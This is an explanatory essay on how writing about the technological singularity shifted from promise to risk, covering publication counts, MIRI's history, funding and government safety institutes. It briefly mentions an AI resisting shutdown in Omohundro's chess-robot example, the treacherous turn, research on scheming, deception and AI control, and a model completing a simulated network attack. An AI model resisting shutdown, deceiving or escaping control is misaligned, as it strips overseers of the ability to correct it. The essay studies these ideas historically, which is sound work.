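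The table of Scopus documents has one from 1995 and then none until 2011. In between, Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, Bostrom defined existential risk and Omohundro described a chess robot that resists being switched off. None of this work appears in the table, because these writers used other names for the subject or published outside the journals and conferences that Scopus covers. Part of the later growth must therefore come from wider use of the phrase "AI safety".

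Azmi and colleagues also mapped which keywords appear together. "Existential risk", "superintelligence" and "value alignment" are strongly linked, while "robustness", "adversarial attacks" and "cybersecurity" represent more immediate technical concerns. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model err, such as a slightly altered road sign that a self-driving car misidentifies. Research on long-term danger is thus one recognisable part of the AI safety literature, alongside work on these immediate concerns.

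The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks technical research, used a still broader definition. It trained a machine learning model to recognise anything commonly associated with the safety or security of AI. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles related to AI safety published between 2018 and 2023. In its *Documentation*, ETO calls its figures estimates and concedes that there is no objectively correct answer to whether a given article is AI safety research.

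Authors' nationalities suggest that these datasets cover rather different communities. American and British authors account for around 60 percent of the existential risk publications in Jehn and colleagues' dataset, and about 56 percent of the documents that Azmi and colleagues found by searching for "AI safety". In ETO's *ai safety* data for 2019 to 2024, they appear on at most 25 percent of articles. Some articles in ETO's data don't list nationality, which lowers that figure, but the gap is large. People who write about existential risk seem to overlap much more with those who use the phrase "AI safety" than with those who do safety research in ETO's sense.

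### Safety at the machine learning conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and the most useful count covers three of the leading ones, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026 as AI safety. The count excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
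|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

These figures take the overall growth of AI research into account. The number of safety papers grew 111-fold from 2019 to 2026, because the conferences grew 4.4-fold and safety's share of accepted papers grew 25-fold. If safety had kept its 2019 share, the conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999.

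The definition is also narrower than ETO's or Juric and colleagues'. It covers advanced AI and misalignment, while fairness, explainability and general reliability fall into other categories. A paper on racial bias in a hiring program could therefore count as safety research under Juric and colleagues' definition but not under this one.

Even so, few of the papers are directly about the kind of disaster Bostrom described. The largest group, with 657 papers, is on interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. Another 457 are on training models to behave as intended. Only 34 are on scheming and deception, the subject closest to Bostrom's treacherous turn, and 9 are on keeping control of a model that might be working against its developers. Research in the larger groups could help prevent a catastrophe, but companies also need it to sell reliable chatbots, so the numbers don't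 show what the authors were worried about.

The language model's judgements depend on how authors describe their own work. If researchers who would once have presented a paper as a contribution to understanding neural networks now mention safety in the abstract, the safety share will rise without any change in what they study. This relabelling would be a change in framing, but a much smaller one than a new research programme. Most of the growth has come from people outside the specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to such an organisation or its funders. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available texts had one.

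### How the definition changes the size of the field

Publication counts depend on how broadly a search defines risk. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, a systematic review, McLean, Read and colleagues found only sixteen peer-reviewed articles on the dangers of AGI that met their criteria. For *AI Risk Management*, Bernardelli and Giudici (2025) searched Scopus for "AI risk" or "artificial intelligence risk" in titles and keywords and found 129 documents. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2022 to 53 in 2024. Their definition of risk includes biased decisions, job losses and model failures as well as existential threats. The most-cited documents in their sample include Sotala and Yampolskiy's review of catastrophic risks from AGI and a scheme for managing AI in banks.

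| Dataset | What it covers | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| McLean and colleagues | Risks of AGI | 16 |
| Bareis and colleagues | AI and existential risk | 81 |
| Bernardelli and Giudici | "AI risk" of any kind | 129 |
| Azmi and colleagues | The phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI" | 608 |
| Jehn and colleagues | Existential and global catastrophic risks of all kinds | 1,105 |
| Three machine learning conferences | Safety of advanced AI | 2,328 |
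| ETO | AI safety in a very broad sense | about 45,000 |

Citation counts have the same problem. ETO reports that the average safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The 608 documents in Azmi and colleagues' dataset have 3,971 citations, or about 6.5 each. More than half of the documents date from 2024 or 2025 and have had little time to be cited, which probably explains much of the difference. But the high average in ETO's data clearly doesn't measure the influence of the narrower literature. A citation also doesn't imply agreement, since critics of an argument have to cite it too.

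### Why more papers about risk need not mean less hope

A search for "existential risk" finds only texts that already use the language of risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that scholars published 10 papers presenting superintelligence as a danger and 40 presenting it as an opportunity in 2010, then 150 danger papers and 600 opportunity papers in 2023. The search would show fifteenfold growth, which might suggest that academics had become alarmed, but danger papers would make up 20 percent of the total in both years. Researchers would have to count the opportunity papers too to find out whether the balance had changed, and none of the searches above was designed to do that.

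Bostrom introduced "existential risk" as a technical term in 2002, so a search for it would miss Vinge's 1993 paper, despite its warning about human extinction. Similarly, Jehn and colleagues' dataset contains little of the large literature on nuclear war, because scholars in that field had their own vocabulary long before the term appeared. A low count for the 1990s is therefore poor evidence that writers of the time were unconcerned.

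Academic publishing on AI of every kind has grown as well. ETO found that the number of safety articles rose by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, but they still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that between 2019 and 2024, articles on AI in medicine increased by 213 percent and articles on large language models by 886 percent. On its own, growth in safety research is therefore weak evidence of alarm, since a busier field will produce more papers on nearly every subject. The conference figures are better evidence because they show safety growing relative to other subjects.

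The databases also omit much of the relevant writing. Jehn and colleagues note that much technical work on AGI appears on websites such as the Alignment Forum, and cite a study finding that only a small fraction of alignment research had appeared in traditional academic outlets. If authors now send to journals what they would once have posted online, the counts will rise even if nobody is writing more. OpenAlex can search the full text of only some documents. If it has the full text of a larger share of recent papers than of old ones, part of the growth that Jehn and colleagues found comes from the catalogue's uneven coverage.

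### Has anyone measured the tone?

No study appears to measure whether academic texts on the singularity have become more hopeful or more fearful. The closest is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Fast and Horvitz (2016) analysed thirty years of coverage in *The New York Times*. They found that discussion of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of it had grown in recent years. Hopes for AI in healthcare and education had also grown, so counting only the worries would have been misleading.

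*Navigating artificial general intelligence development* (2025) used software that groups similar texts to identify five themes in writing on AGI, including its effects on society, its ethics and designs inspired by the brain. These themes are topics, so they don't show whether a paper on AGI's effects on society is enthusiastic or alarmed.

*Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022) measures whether papers on machine learning and language processing present an improvement or mainly criticise existing methods, not whether they treat AI as an opportunity or a risk. By this measure, 2.3 percent of the machine learning papers and 3.9 percent of the language papers were negative. A paper announcing a big step towards superintelligence would count as positive, however dangerous that step might be.

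A philosophical article, *Technological Singularity: A Nuanced and Contextual Approach to Potential Scenarios* (2026), describes most accounts of the singularity as a choice between utopia and dystopia. This is an impression of the literature rather than a count. The article also defines the singularity, as scholars understand it, as a scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable. None of the three main meanings that Sandberg identified in 2009 included a loss of control. If other articles now define the singularity the same way, the word has come to mean a danger, but one article can't establish that change.

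A study of tone would need search terms that favour neither opportunity nor risk. Researchers could search for "technological singularity", "intelligence explosion", "superintelligence", "ultraintelligent machine" or "artificial general intelligence", without using "risk", "safety" or "benefit" as search terms. They would then draw equal samples from each period, matched by type of publication. With a hundred texts from each period, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points for a share near 50 percent, and about fourteen for the difference between two periods. Samples of that size could reveal a large reversal but not a slight drift.

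Human readers could apply Entman's scheme to each text. Counting positive and negative words would not be enough, because a hopeful sentence such as "Superintelligence will end disease and death" can contain negative words. The readers should separately record how likely the author thinks superintelligence is, so that a sceptic who expects nothing to happen does not count as an optimist. They should also judge each text without knowing its author or date, as far as the text allows.

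Two people should read each text independently, and the researchers should check that they agree more often than they would by luck. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the readers agree on 80 percent of texts and would agree on 50 percent by chance, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. That is reasonable agreement, but the readers still disagree on one text in five. Once human readers had settled a few hundred cases, researchers could test whether a language model matches their judgements and then use it to classify thousands more.

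The study would also need a comparison with writing on other subjects, because academic language as a whole changes over time. *Has Psychology Become More Positive?* found that positive emotional words became 48 percent more frequent in abstracts of psychology articles between 1970 and 2017, and negative ones 41 percent more frequent. A researcher who had looked only at the negative words would have concluded that psychologists were becoming more negative. Papers on another powerful technology, such as genetic engineering, would make a good comparison.

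Finally, researchers should follow individual authors over time to see whether a shift comes from authors changing their minds or from newcomers. Suppose three of ten authors in the 1990s saw superintelligence mainly as a danger, and four of the same ten do so today. Ninety newcomers have joined them, of whom sixty-three see it as a danger. The share of worried authors has risen from 30 to 67 percent, but only one of the original ten has changed their mind.

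## What do the institutions' names, missions and money show?

Institutions have to tell donors and tax authorities what they are for, so their records help show when their aims changed. The Singularity Institute is the most useful case. Between 2000 and 2013 it revised its stated purpose three times, sold its conference to a more optimistic organisation and dropped "Singularity" from its name.

### Did the Singularity Institute begin by trying to speed up AI?

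A common claim is that Yudkowsky founded the institute to speed up AI and turned to safety only later. The best evidence for this is *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), written shortly before the founding. It proposed a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" that would help create a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky wanted volunteers to write the core software and a whole industry to grow up around it, because he thought no single team could work fast enough. He hoped politicians would not interfere. If they did, he thought supporters should be ready to fight or evade regulation, and he mentioned moving the project to Australia or China.

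Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence built quickly because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superintelligence could prevent this if it came first. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, but added that people should proceed with great care. In 2000, Yudkowsky defined failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the solar system, since that would rule out a singularity for good, and wrote that billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

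Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the institute that July. Timelines gives the purposes it stated on its tax forms, which begin as follows:

| First used | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 2010 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
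| 2013 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" |

The word "Friendly" appeared in the institute's first tax return, so the common claim is too simple. But the founders meant to build the machine themselves. When the institute became tax-exempt in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" and that it was beginning to promote Friendly AI to other projects. The wording of the first return may also date from slightly after the founding, because American charities file each year's return after the year ends. By then Yudkowsky was writing *Creating Friendly AI*.

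The Singularity Institute later exaggerated in the other direction, writing in its *December 2012 Newsletter* that it had argued since its founding that self-improving AI was an existential risk. Bostrom did not publish his definition of "existential risk" until 2002, and in 2001 Yudkowsky still regarded Friendliness as a precaution.

Safety appears in some form in the first three purposes, but the institute's own part in building the AI shrinks. In 2000 it planned to create one. By 2010 it planned to develop the theory, and in 2013 building a superintelligence came last in a list of four activities, to be done only "as necessary". Its projects changed similarly. In 2001 it started work on Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI, and cancelled it two years later. In 2008 it helped pay for OpenCog, an AGI project led by Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director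 of research. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after the institute lost interest in OpenCog, and published an essay rejecting what he called the institute's "scary idea".

The 2010 purpose was also the first to mention human survival. The institute now wanted to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by a charity evaluator, had already described the mission as lowering the risks of creating an AI far more capable than humans.

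The institute still wrote about the benefits AI could bring. In the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), its president wrote that machines with stable, beneficial goals could bring "unprecedented well-being". The plan calls for research on a "positive singularity" and describes the institute as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. In their paper on those risks, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that safe AI could help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war. The 2013 statement of purpose, which refers to a "positive impact", sounds more optimistic than the 2010 one. The main change between 2000 and 2013 was that the institute stopped trying to build the first superintelligence and focused on ensuring that whoever built it did so safely.

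### Who kept the word "Singularity"?

The institute started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, in 2006 with Kurzweil and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. The conference covered risks as well as benefits from the start. The announcement for the second one, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, advertised seventeen speakers on the "promise and peril" of advanced AI. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that about 600 people came and considered whether an AI might turn the whole earth, including its inhabitants, into computing material. MIRI's archive page, *Singularity Summit*, lists Kurzweil, Bostrom, Chalmers, Hanson and Norvig among the speakers over the years.

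By 2011 the Summit attracted about a thousand people and was starting to make a profit. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of figures from the institute's tax returns, lists $282,134 that year from "program services", or 30 percent of its revenue. That category would include conference tickets. The institute, which was worried about catastrophe, thus earned much of its income from an event that also featured Kurzweil.

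Meanwhile, Kurzweil had helped found a separate organisation, Singularity University. It was housed at NASA's research park in California, and NASA (2009) quoted him as saying that it would foster leaders who would create a "uniquely creative and productive future world". It taught students and executives how to use fast-improving technologies to tackle problems such as disease and energy shortages. According to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, Google gave it $1.5 million a year for a time, more than the Singularity Institute's total revenue in 2010 or 2011.

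The two organisations were easy to confuse. In *The Singularity Wars*, a sympathetic observer's history, Fox (2013) wrote that they had almost nothing in common except the word "singularity". Yudkowsky used it to mean the intelligence explosion and Kurzweil used it to mean accelerating change, while the university mostly taught people about the next generation of gadgets, which Yudkowsky called "technoyay". Fox also wrote that Kurzweil had served on the institute's board until 2010. Someone who had looked at the minutes replied that, because of a misunderstanding, Kurzweil hadn't known he was on the board for most of that time.

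In December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. It planned to add sessions on medicine, energy, entrepreneurship and design to the Summit. The institute put most of the proceeds into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", so the enthusiasts' money helped pay for research on the danger. ProPublica lists about $332,000 from the institute's asset sales in 2012 and $366,000 in 2013. It doesn't identify the assets, but the Summit may account for much of this.

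The sale obliged the institute to change its name, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". It added that its mission "of course, remains the same". On his website, Yudkowsky advised readers to forget the word "Singularity", which had acquired "unsavory connotations". A year later, Bostrom gave a similar reason for avoiding the word.

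The renaming followed from a sale, and the people involved said their aims had not changed, so it is poor evidence that anybody had become more worried. It does show how hopeful and worried people came to use different terms. They had shared the word "singularity" and a conference for years. When they separated, the hopeful organisation kept both, and the worried one took a name that Fox thought would suit any AI research group.

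The money and the new name accompanied a change in the institute's work, which MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) describes as a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. The institute had begun holding week-long workshops on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had attacked Bill Hibbard's idea of training machines on smiling faces, but the institute had just given Hibbard a $1,000 prize for work on safe AI and made him a research associate.

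MIRI then gave up most of this research, though its name still contains the word "Research". Since 2024 its main aim has been to persuade the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky had already demanded an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs in *Time* magazine in 2023, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He and his colleagues had once written that a restrictive global treaty would be very difficult to enforce, and in 2000 he had been planning how to evade much weaker rules. This change in position is far bigger than any change in the institute's name.

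### The university centres

Universities were slower to set up institutes on the subject. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with early money from an Oxford school endowed by the computing author James Martin. Its name suggests neither hope nor fear. The older transhumanist interests were still visible in 2013, when Fox described the institute as researching "various transhumanist topics", with a strong programme on existential risk and machine intelligence.

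The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, naming it after the threats it would study, those that could end humanity or civilisation. CNET ran the headline "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk" that November, but a commenter on Fox's history wrote the following year that the centre still had no funding and was waiting to hear about a grant. Tallinn became one of its early donors.

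Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and the foundation Open Philanthropy promptly gave it $5.6 million over two years. The center aims to turn AI research towards systems that are provably beneficial to people. This aim frames the danger as an engineering problem, which fits more easily into a computer science department than the study of global catastrophe does.

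These names can mislead as a summary of how the subject developed, because the founders held their views before the centres existed. Bostrom published *Existential Risks* three years before he had an institute, and in a 2003 book Rees gave civilisation only even odds of surviving the century. The centres gave the founders staff, students and a university affiliation, which made it easier for younger scholars to make a career of the subject.

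Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, when more people were worried about AI than ever. The institute's leaders blamed a long dispute with the philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. The closure is therefore weak evidence of how academics regarded the danger.

### From private donors to foundations

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky hoped the singularity would become a popular cause among Silicon Valley millionaires, and donors of that kind did later fund the institute. Thiel offered to match $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–6, and Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched up to $125,000 five years later. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists ten donors who have each given at least $500,000, including Tallinn, Thiel's foundation and several people who made fortunes in cryptocurrency.

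These sums were small by the standards of scientific research, and almost none of the money reached ordinary university departments. This changed in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded the year before, gave about $7 million to thirty-seven research teams. Most of the money came from Elon Musk. Timelines credits the Singularity Summit with getting the physicist Max Tegmark, another of the institute's founders, interested in the subject. The grants followed that year's open letter, and neither the applicants nor the letter's signatories had to predict a catastrophe.

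Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, soon became the largest funder. It grew out of GiveWell, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky had explained in 2012 why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations about the technical research". Such a grant shows that the donor thinks the problem is important, but not that it admires the research. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI totalled more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

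MIRI's income also has not followed academic interest in the danger. Its revenue reached $25.6 million in 2021, more than three-quarters of it from two gifts of cryptocurrency. Revenue then stayed below $2 million a year from 2022 to 2024, while Hinton, Bengio and others were bringing the risk of extinction into public debate. MIRI had savings, so it may have had less need to raise money.

### Did the money come before the papers?

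A dataset compiled in 2026 lets readers compare funding with publications across the field of AI safety. It covers 129 organisations and people and contains 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations. Its compiler took the events from funders' announcements, tax filings, government pages and researchers' own histories, and labelled each with its date, research topic, source and a confidence rating. The yearly counts of preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) come from separate keyword searches.

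The dataset lists about $764 million in grants and public programmes:

| Source | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 177 |
| UK AI Safety Institute (now AI Security Institute) | 159 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, largely Tallinn's money | 144 |
| UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 74 |
| Future of Life Institute | 39 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 37 |
| All others | 134 |

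Private donors account for about $415 million of this and governments for $339 million, nearly all of it since 2023. The two are not quite comparable, because some of the government figures are budgets for several years ahead, and Open Philanthropy's own annual totals add up to much more than the individual grants listed, at about $305 million.

Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety research rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to a peak of $82 million in 2021. A search designed to count each safety preprint only once found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. Money from Open Philanthropy, the biggest private donor, therefore came before most of the papers, while most of the government money came during the surge in papers. We would expect this order if early grants paid to train the people who later wrote the papers, but also if ChatGPT prompted most of the papers.

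The order also differed between topics:

- Control, or keeping a possibly disobedient AI from doing harm: money came first. Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021, and its researchers set out a formal programme on the subject in 2023.
- Evaluations, or testing models for dangerous abilities: the work came first. Specialist groups began in 2022 and 2023, but nearly all of the $97 million in listed funding dates from 2024 and 2025.
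- Interpretability: there was hardly any listed money at all. Preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, on grants of about $1 million in total.

The compiler calculated that interpretability had 37 times as many papers as expected from its grants. The expected number is a topic's grants multiplied by the field's average number of papers per dollar. If the average were ten papers per million dollars, a topic with $2 million in grants and 100 papers would have five times the expected number. The calculation compares totals, so it can't show whether money or papers came first. The figure is also misleading because AI companies such as Anthropic do much of the best-known interpretability research and pay for it themselves, and the dataset doesn't count their spending on salaries and computers as grants.

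Money for AI safety is hard to separate from other AI money. Open Philanthropy's spending jumped from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, mostly because of a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit laboratory but already intended to build AGI. A donor worried about the danger was thus funding much the same plan the Singularity Institute had in 2000, to have careful people build AGI.

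The dataset contains only nine events up to 2013, so the fall in general strategy and theory from 67 percent of events in that period to 6 percent since 2024 is weak evidence of a move from philosophy to engineering. The compiler also collected recent years in much more detail, and left out the Singularity Institute's first five years by dating it from 2005, when it reoriented towards risk. Organisations devoted to the promise of AI, such as Singularity University, fall outside the dataset's subject. Companies have spent far more than $764 million on building AI, so the rise in safety funding is no evidence that people with money have become more fearful than hopeful.

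### Governments and the word "safety"

The most official names reflecting the risk framing came from governments. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Canada, Australia and others followed. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Paris summit, also in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and governments there talked more about using AI and less about its dangers. Open Philanthropy also changed its name, to Coefficient Giving, although that had more to do with bringing in other donors.

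These changes suggest that by 2025 governments wanted to sound more enthusiastic about AI, while many prominent scientists were sounding more alarmed. But a new name was again a poor guide to the work. "Security" suggests attacks by people more than machines escaping control, but the British institute still tests models for dangerous abilities. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Another company's model did the same later that month.

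## Why did the framing change?

A few writers began to frame the singularity as a risk between about 2000 and 2008, but most of the academics who adopted that framing did so after 2012. Its origin and its spread may have had different causes. A breakthrough in 2012 can't explain why Yudkowsky changed his mind a decade earlier, and the reasoning that persuaded him may not be what persuaded Hinton.

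Scholars and participants have offered five main explanations, and each has its own implications for timing.

| If the cause was | we should find that |
|---|---|
| Better arguments | people start to worry soon after meeting the arguments, most of which date from 2000 to 2008 |
| Progress in AI | worry rises after big technical advances, from 2012 and especially from 2022 |
| Community-building and funding | worry follows institutes, grants and careers advice, from 2005 onwards |
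| A rebranding of transhumanism | transhumanists decide that they need a better image before they start issuing warnings |
| Famous commentators | worry follows celebrity warnings, mostly from 2014 onwards |

The dates can rule out some of these causes for a given period, but they can't prove that any one was responsible, because several could have operated at once.

### Old arguments and new machines

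People who study the danger tend to credit the arguments for the change in framing. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history by people in the field, describes research on existential safety as having matured from "pure speculation".

The explanation that better arguments changed the framing fits the start of the shift well. Yudkowsky went from enthusiasm to alarm between 2000 and 2004, when AI was advancing slowly and the subject attracted little money. Joy was the best-known person warning of the danger, but Yudkowsky rejected his remedy. Bostrom gave the danger more weight as he worked out the reasoning. However, the account of Yudkowsky's change of mind comes largely from his own memoirs, and most people would rather believe that reasons changed their minds. Even he mentioned a social cause, since his first doubts involved one of his donors.

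The basic fear was much older. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that "the dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines improved. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro added an explanation of how a machine could be deadly without any hostility toward people.

The arguments explain much less about why the risk framing spread. They were nearly complete by 2008, yet the AAAI panel dismissed the danger in 2009. Perhaps its members had not read them, since much of this work was published in places AI researchers seldom read. *Superintelligence* reached far more readers in 2014. But many experts who think catastrophic risks deserve concern have never heard of instrumental convergence, so they must have formed their views another way.

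Progress in AI came too late to explain the origin of the risk framing, but its timing fits the framing's spread. In 2012 a neural network built by Hinton and two students had an error rate of about 15 percent in a major image-recognition contest, against 26 percent for the runner-up. A program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The changes of mind that Selman and Hinton described came after such advances, as did the biggest shift in researchers' forecasts.

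Progress in AI can make superintelligence seem near without making it seem bad. Kurzweil took the same advances as confirmation of his hopes. In the talk *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos discussed "interpretative flexibility", the idea that different social groups can see different things in the same technology. People who thought deep learning could lead to catastrophe had usually encountered the older arguments about AI risk, at least second-hand.

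A comparison with nanotechnology suggests that progress in AI was still essential to the change in framing. In 2002 Bostrom considered nanotechnology the greater danger. Drexler and Joy had publicised its risks, and in 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried too. But nobody came close to building tiny machines that could copy themselves out of ordinary matter, and the concern faded. One comparison can't prove much, but concern about AI would probably have faded too if the technology had stalled.

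### How a community recruits

Progress in AI can't fully explain why the risk framing spread. In Jehn and colleagues' dataset, papers on other catastrophes multiplied about as fast as papers on AI, and better AI gives researchers no reason to write about asteroids. New institutes and donors are the obvious candidates for what enlarged the whole field. Better AI is a more plausible cause at the machine learning conferences, where the share of papers on safety rose mostly after 2022 and mainly outside the specialist organisations.

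Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They traced its ideas to the study of existential risk and two related movements. Effective altruists try to find out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and longtermists hold that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Ahmed and colleagues then analysed four sites where members develop these ideas and pass them on:

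- web forums and careers advice, where newcomers meet the ideas and learn which jobs might help;
- AI forecasting, which supplies dates and probabilities;
- AI safety research, which turns a moral concern into technical problems;
- prize competitions, which offer people money to work on those problems.

They illustrated the process with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads safety papers that other members posted on the forums. The sites can reinforce one another. A forecast of AGI within ten years, for example, gives the student a reason to change careers, and the student's research then gives forecasters more to discuss.

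This is a convincing description of how people enter the field, but Ahmed and colleagues did not measure how many of them the community had converted. People already worried about AI are more likely to visit such forums. The description also isn't evidence of whether the members are right, since medical schools also recruit young people and teach them shared values and methods.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, responded that the community is harder to dismiss than it looks because it has members in many countries and professions, including computer scientists who could lose money if governments regulated AI strictly. Frazier overstated the case by mentioning Floridi's group at Yale, since Floridi had called true AI utterly implausible. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that researchers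 who built their own institutions outside academia may have left behind some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky were already worried about the risks before they had university institutes or large grants, so that support can't explain where the concern came from. Institutes and donors did keep a few people working on the subject while most academics ignored it, and Open Philanthropy's money came early enough to have helped the concern spread.

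The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX is a rough test of how quickly funding has an effect. In 2022 FTX financed a Future Fund that supported many of the community's projects. FTX went bankrupt that November, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the fund dissolved. New money from FTX therefore can't have set off the public warnings of 2023, although earlier grants had paid to train people who were ready to explain the danger when journalists and ministers asked.

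### Was it transhumanism under another name?

The working paper *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that the change was deliberate, calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". It argues that by the late 1990s the Extropians' libertarian politics and unrestrained optimism had come to embarrass transhumanists who wanted universities and governments to listen, and that these transhumanists kept their goals but began to present them as humanitarian.

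According to Gleiberman, some transhumanists stressed the lives that new technologies would save. In 2002, for instance, the Singularity Institute told donors that the singularity was the most effective way to turn money into good for the greatest number of people. Others stressed the existential risks of the same technologies. Gleiberman thinks the warnings worked better because of "inoculation", which means protecting a project from criticism by admitting its faults in advance. The warnings also led people to argue about how to make superintelligence safe instead of whether anybody should build it.

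The most direct evidence of a plan is a 2002 document by James Hughes, a transhumanist colleague of Bostrom's. Hughes urged transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and to support government action that would make new technologies "safe, effective, and equitably distributed". Gleiberman also draws on Bostrom's 2002 and 2003 papers, later statements by effective altruists, and grant records.

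The document comes too late to explain the warnings, although Hughes did want to improve the movement's image. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and Gleiberman cites a copy of Bostrom's home page archived in February 2001 for the claim that transhumanists thought the singularity might end in human extinction. Hughes's wording also resembles the rules for a new medicine, whereas telling the public that a technology might kill everybody is an unlikely way to reassure them.

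The document is only weak evidence that the warnings were public relations, because sincere people also worry about their reputations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group would produce such a document 90 percent of the time if its warnings were public relations, and 60 percent of the time if it believed them but also wanted respect. Finding the document then multiplies the odds of public relations over sincerity by 1.5, so a reader who had put the chance of public relations at 20 percent would raise it to about 27 percent.

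Bostrom's early papers also did little to conceal his transhumanism. He published *Existential Risks* in the transhumanists' own journal and defined existential risk partly as humanity's failure to reach a posthuman future. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, retells a story from his Oxford institute about how he won the support of the donor James Martin. In the story, Bostrom talked to Martin at a dinner about both existential risk and transhumanism. The details are hazy after twenty years, but Bostrom probably would not have mentioned transhumanism to a donor if he had been trying to hide it.

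Gleiberman is right that the goals survived. Bostrom said in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence, and in 2018 Nate Soares wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping us out. Their warnings can still be sincere, because people who expect a great deal from a technology have more to lose if it goes wrong. Soares has since joined Yudkowsky in calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. They may want it eventually, but a call for a ban is hard to read as promotion. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is similarly demanding, advising developers to go slowly enough to bring existential risk below something like 0.001 percent a century.

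The grants are better evidence of what the warnings led to than of why people issued them. Open Philanthropy gave about $4.7 million to a biotechnology laboratory at MIT in the name of biosecurity, and $8.3 million to research on ageing. It paid for safety work by the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, who co-founded a company that makes warehouse robots, and also backed OpenAI. Gleiberman compares safety researchers and the people building more powerful AI to a good cop and a bad cop working towards the same result. Safety money may well have sped up AI, but that doesn't show that donors intended it to, and the AI grants came too late to explain what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote before 2008.

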